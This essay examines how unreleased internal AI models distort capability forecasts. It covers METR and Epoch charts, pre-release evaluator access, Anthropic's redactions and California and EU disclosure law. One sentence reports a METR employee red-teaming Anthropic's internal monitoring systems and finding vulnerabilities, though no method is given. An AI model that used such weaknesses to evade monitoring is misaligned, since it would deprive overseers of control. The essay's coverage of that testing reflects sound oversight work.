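Many forecasts start from a chart of public models, so it matters what a release delay does to the chart. Suppose that frontier capability, measured by the length of task a system can complete, doubles every $D$ months, and that public models trail the frontier by $L$ months. Then

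$$\text{public level} = \text{frontier level} \times 2^{-L/D}$$

If the release delay $L$ and the capability doubling time $D$ are both six months, public models are at half the frontier level. A constant delay shifts a chart of public models later without changing its growth rate, but a changing delay distorts the growth rate too. If the delay lengthens from three months to nine over a year, public models make only six months' worth of progress in that year, and the chart shows a slowdown that didn't happen at the frontier.

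METR publishes one of the most widely used charts of this kind. The chart measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR publishes an estimate "once a model is public" if it can stand behind the number. It also warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR doesn't have the staff to test everything. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and the May 2026 chart still lacked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

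METR may therefore know about a stronger model and leave it off the chart. "Public" also seems to have a fairly loose meaning. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the same month that First Proof's cutoff excluded the full Claude Mythos as unreleased.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, using the overlap between the models tested to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Its FAQ contains no explicit rule about unreleased models, but a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included, so OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model couldn't have qualified with only a contest score and five proofs.

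An internal model with four published scores might qualify, because Epoch AI accepts some results from developers' own reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select flattering results, so it also runs models itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Neither is possible for a model that only the developer can run, so its entry would rest entirely on the scores the company chose to publish. In its separate database of notable models, Epoch AI can list a model as state of the art without a benchmark result if it finds other evidence convincing.

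Anthropic has built an internal version of the index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. METR used this version in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that included three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. *The Indian Express* reported that METR estimated scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

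thezvi argues that the internal models change the picture. With public models alone, a skeptic could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Wildeford goes further and says the acceleration is visible only when you count the internal models. That seems too strong, because an earlier Anthropic estimate was already about 1.7 times the old rate, well within the new estimate's range of uncertainty. Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to other people's, which would inflate the recent scores.

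Forecasting questions can differ in whether they count unreleased systems. A long-running question on the site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced." Under its rules, a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough, so a system that nobody outside the company can run could settle the question. The same system would not count toward a question about the top score on a public leaderboard until outsiders had tested it. Because the rules differ, two forecasters who agree completely about the technology can still give dates a year apart.

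### Updating on GPT-5

Forecasters faced this problem in the summer of 2025, between OpenAI's Olympiad announcement and the release of GPT-5. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a commenter wrote that GPT-5 "may be significantly behind what they have internally," but still thought people should change their expectations if GPT-5 turned out surprisingly good or bad.

When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. *tdko's Shortform* called this strong evidence against the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, because that curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. To match it, public models would have needed a nearly tenfold gain in under five months, and tdko expected GPT-5 to be the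 biggest release of the year.

This was a good argument about what customers would have by December, but a weaker one about the frontier, since OpenAI had just announced that it had another model and would hold it back for months. The Olympiad result didn't refute tdko either, because a model can be excellent at proofs and no better than GPT-5 at fixing software, and OpenAI published no time horizon for the unreleased model. A forecaster could reasonably have made a large update about products, a smaller one in the same direction about the frontier for software, and a separate upward update about mathematics.

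### Giving evaluators early access

Forecasters would have to guess less if outsiders tested models before release. The most established way to do this is for a developer to give an evaluator temporary access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, and Epoch AI ran a pre-release version of Astra on its open Erdős problems. These arrangements began informally. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots and says METR had no formal access commitments at the time.

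The developer usually decides who gets access to an unreleased model. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but companies give it access and free tokens, which it also uses for other research. An evaluator that depends on this access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need funding from developers, but it does need their cooperation, because no British law requires them to hand over unreleased models.

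Evaluators also can't say much before a release. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, they refer to it by a codename, and even the developer's identity is secret. This secrecy is probably a condition of getting access at all, but it means early access mostly improves the report the public gets on release day and seldom lets the public see it sooner.

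The tested version may not be the one that customers get. After the test, the developer can keep training the model, change its default settings or add safeguards. The UK institute tested Astra without its classifiers, which helped show what the model could do but made the test a poor description of the product. Publishing an identifier for the exact version tested and running a short retest after release would solve most of this problem with little extra work.

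### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, as part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. An embedded evaluator could in principle see failed runs, hints from staff, and changes of model halfway through a test, none of which early access shows. Readers most needed this information about OpenAI's work on First Proof and Navier–Stokes.

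METR's November assessment gives some idea of how this could work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the pledge, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic invited METR and, over about 11 weeks, gave it benchmark scores for internal models, training and spending records, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people. It mostly inspected Anthropic's records rather than running tests independently, so any flaws in Anthropic's own tests could carry over into METR's assessment.

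Anthropic could also redact anything it wanted. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and thezvi recounts that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only how much access it had, that there were redactions, and which findings depended on them. McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a serious reason, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about how its best models work.

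Readers also can't connect the findings to products. METR called the three recent models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that these weren't Anthropic's own codenames. If one of them later goes on sale, outsiders won't know which scores belong to it unless Anthropic tells them.

A reviewer invited by a company, even one embedded there, can still disagree with it in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that a staff survey had too few respondents, and questions that were too coarse, to provide much evidence about risk. In March 2026, METR also reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such reviews would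 be more reassuring if someone other than the company chose the evaluator, and if the two sides agreed beforehand on what Anthropic could redact.

### Funds for mathematicians

On October 15, 2026, nine days after OpenAI released its manuscripts, the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. Each company committed $5 million. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), the foundation will award the money, partly through an open call for proposals, and the companies will give funded researchers access to models and computing resources.

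One clear advantage of this arrangement over the others is that the companies don't pick the recipients. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended something similar a week later. The 32 mathematicians at the summit wanted lasting partnerships with industry, guided by the mathematics community.

The fund, however, pays for workshops, conferences and special programs, and isn't mainly a testing program. OpenAI says it should help people understand and build on AI results, including OpenAI's own. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) notes that this is a different job from checking a proof in Lean.

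The announcement also promises access to the companies' models but doesn't say whether this includes unreleased ones. If it covers only public models, the fund closes the part of the gap that comes from compute but not the part that comes from the model. Mathematicians could run Astra for longer, but they couldn't find out how often the October model fails. If the foundation could also get them a fixed copy of an internal model, it would support independent runs on a much wider range of problems than First Proof's ten.

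### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the law requires little further disclosure about models that stay inside a company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

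Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a forecaster can't request them. The act requires developers to publish a report on a new model only when they make the model available to others. The act also concerns catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so a company doesn't have to tell the state if its internal model proves a famous conjecture.

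The European Union's AI Act mainly applies once a developer places a model on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before then. The preamble also exempts some purely internal uses, but under the preamble, models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold that leading models passed years ago. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it.

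The Commission may therefore hear about a powerful model before customers do. The act's requirements are less clear for a developer that never intends to sell the model in Europe, because most of them apply to companies that put models on the market. Neither law requires a developer to tell the public that a particular internal model exists or to publish its scores.
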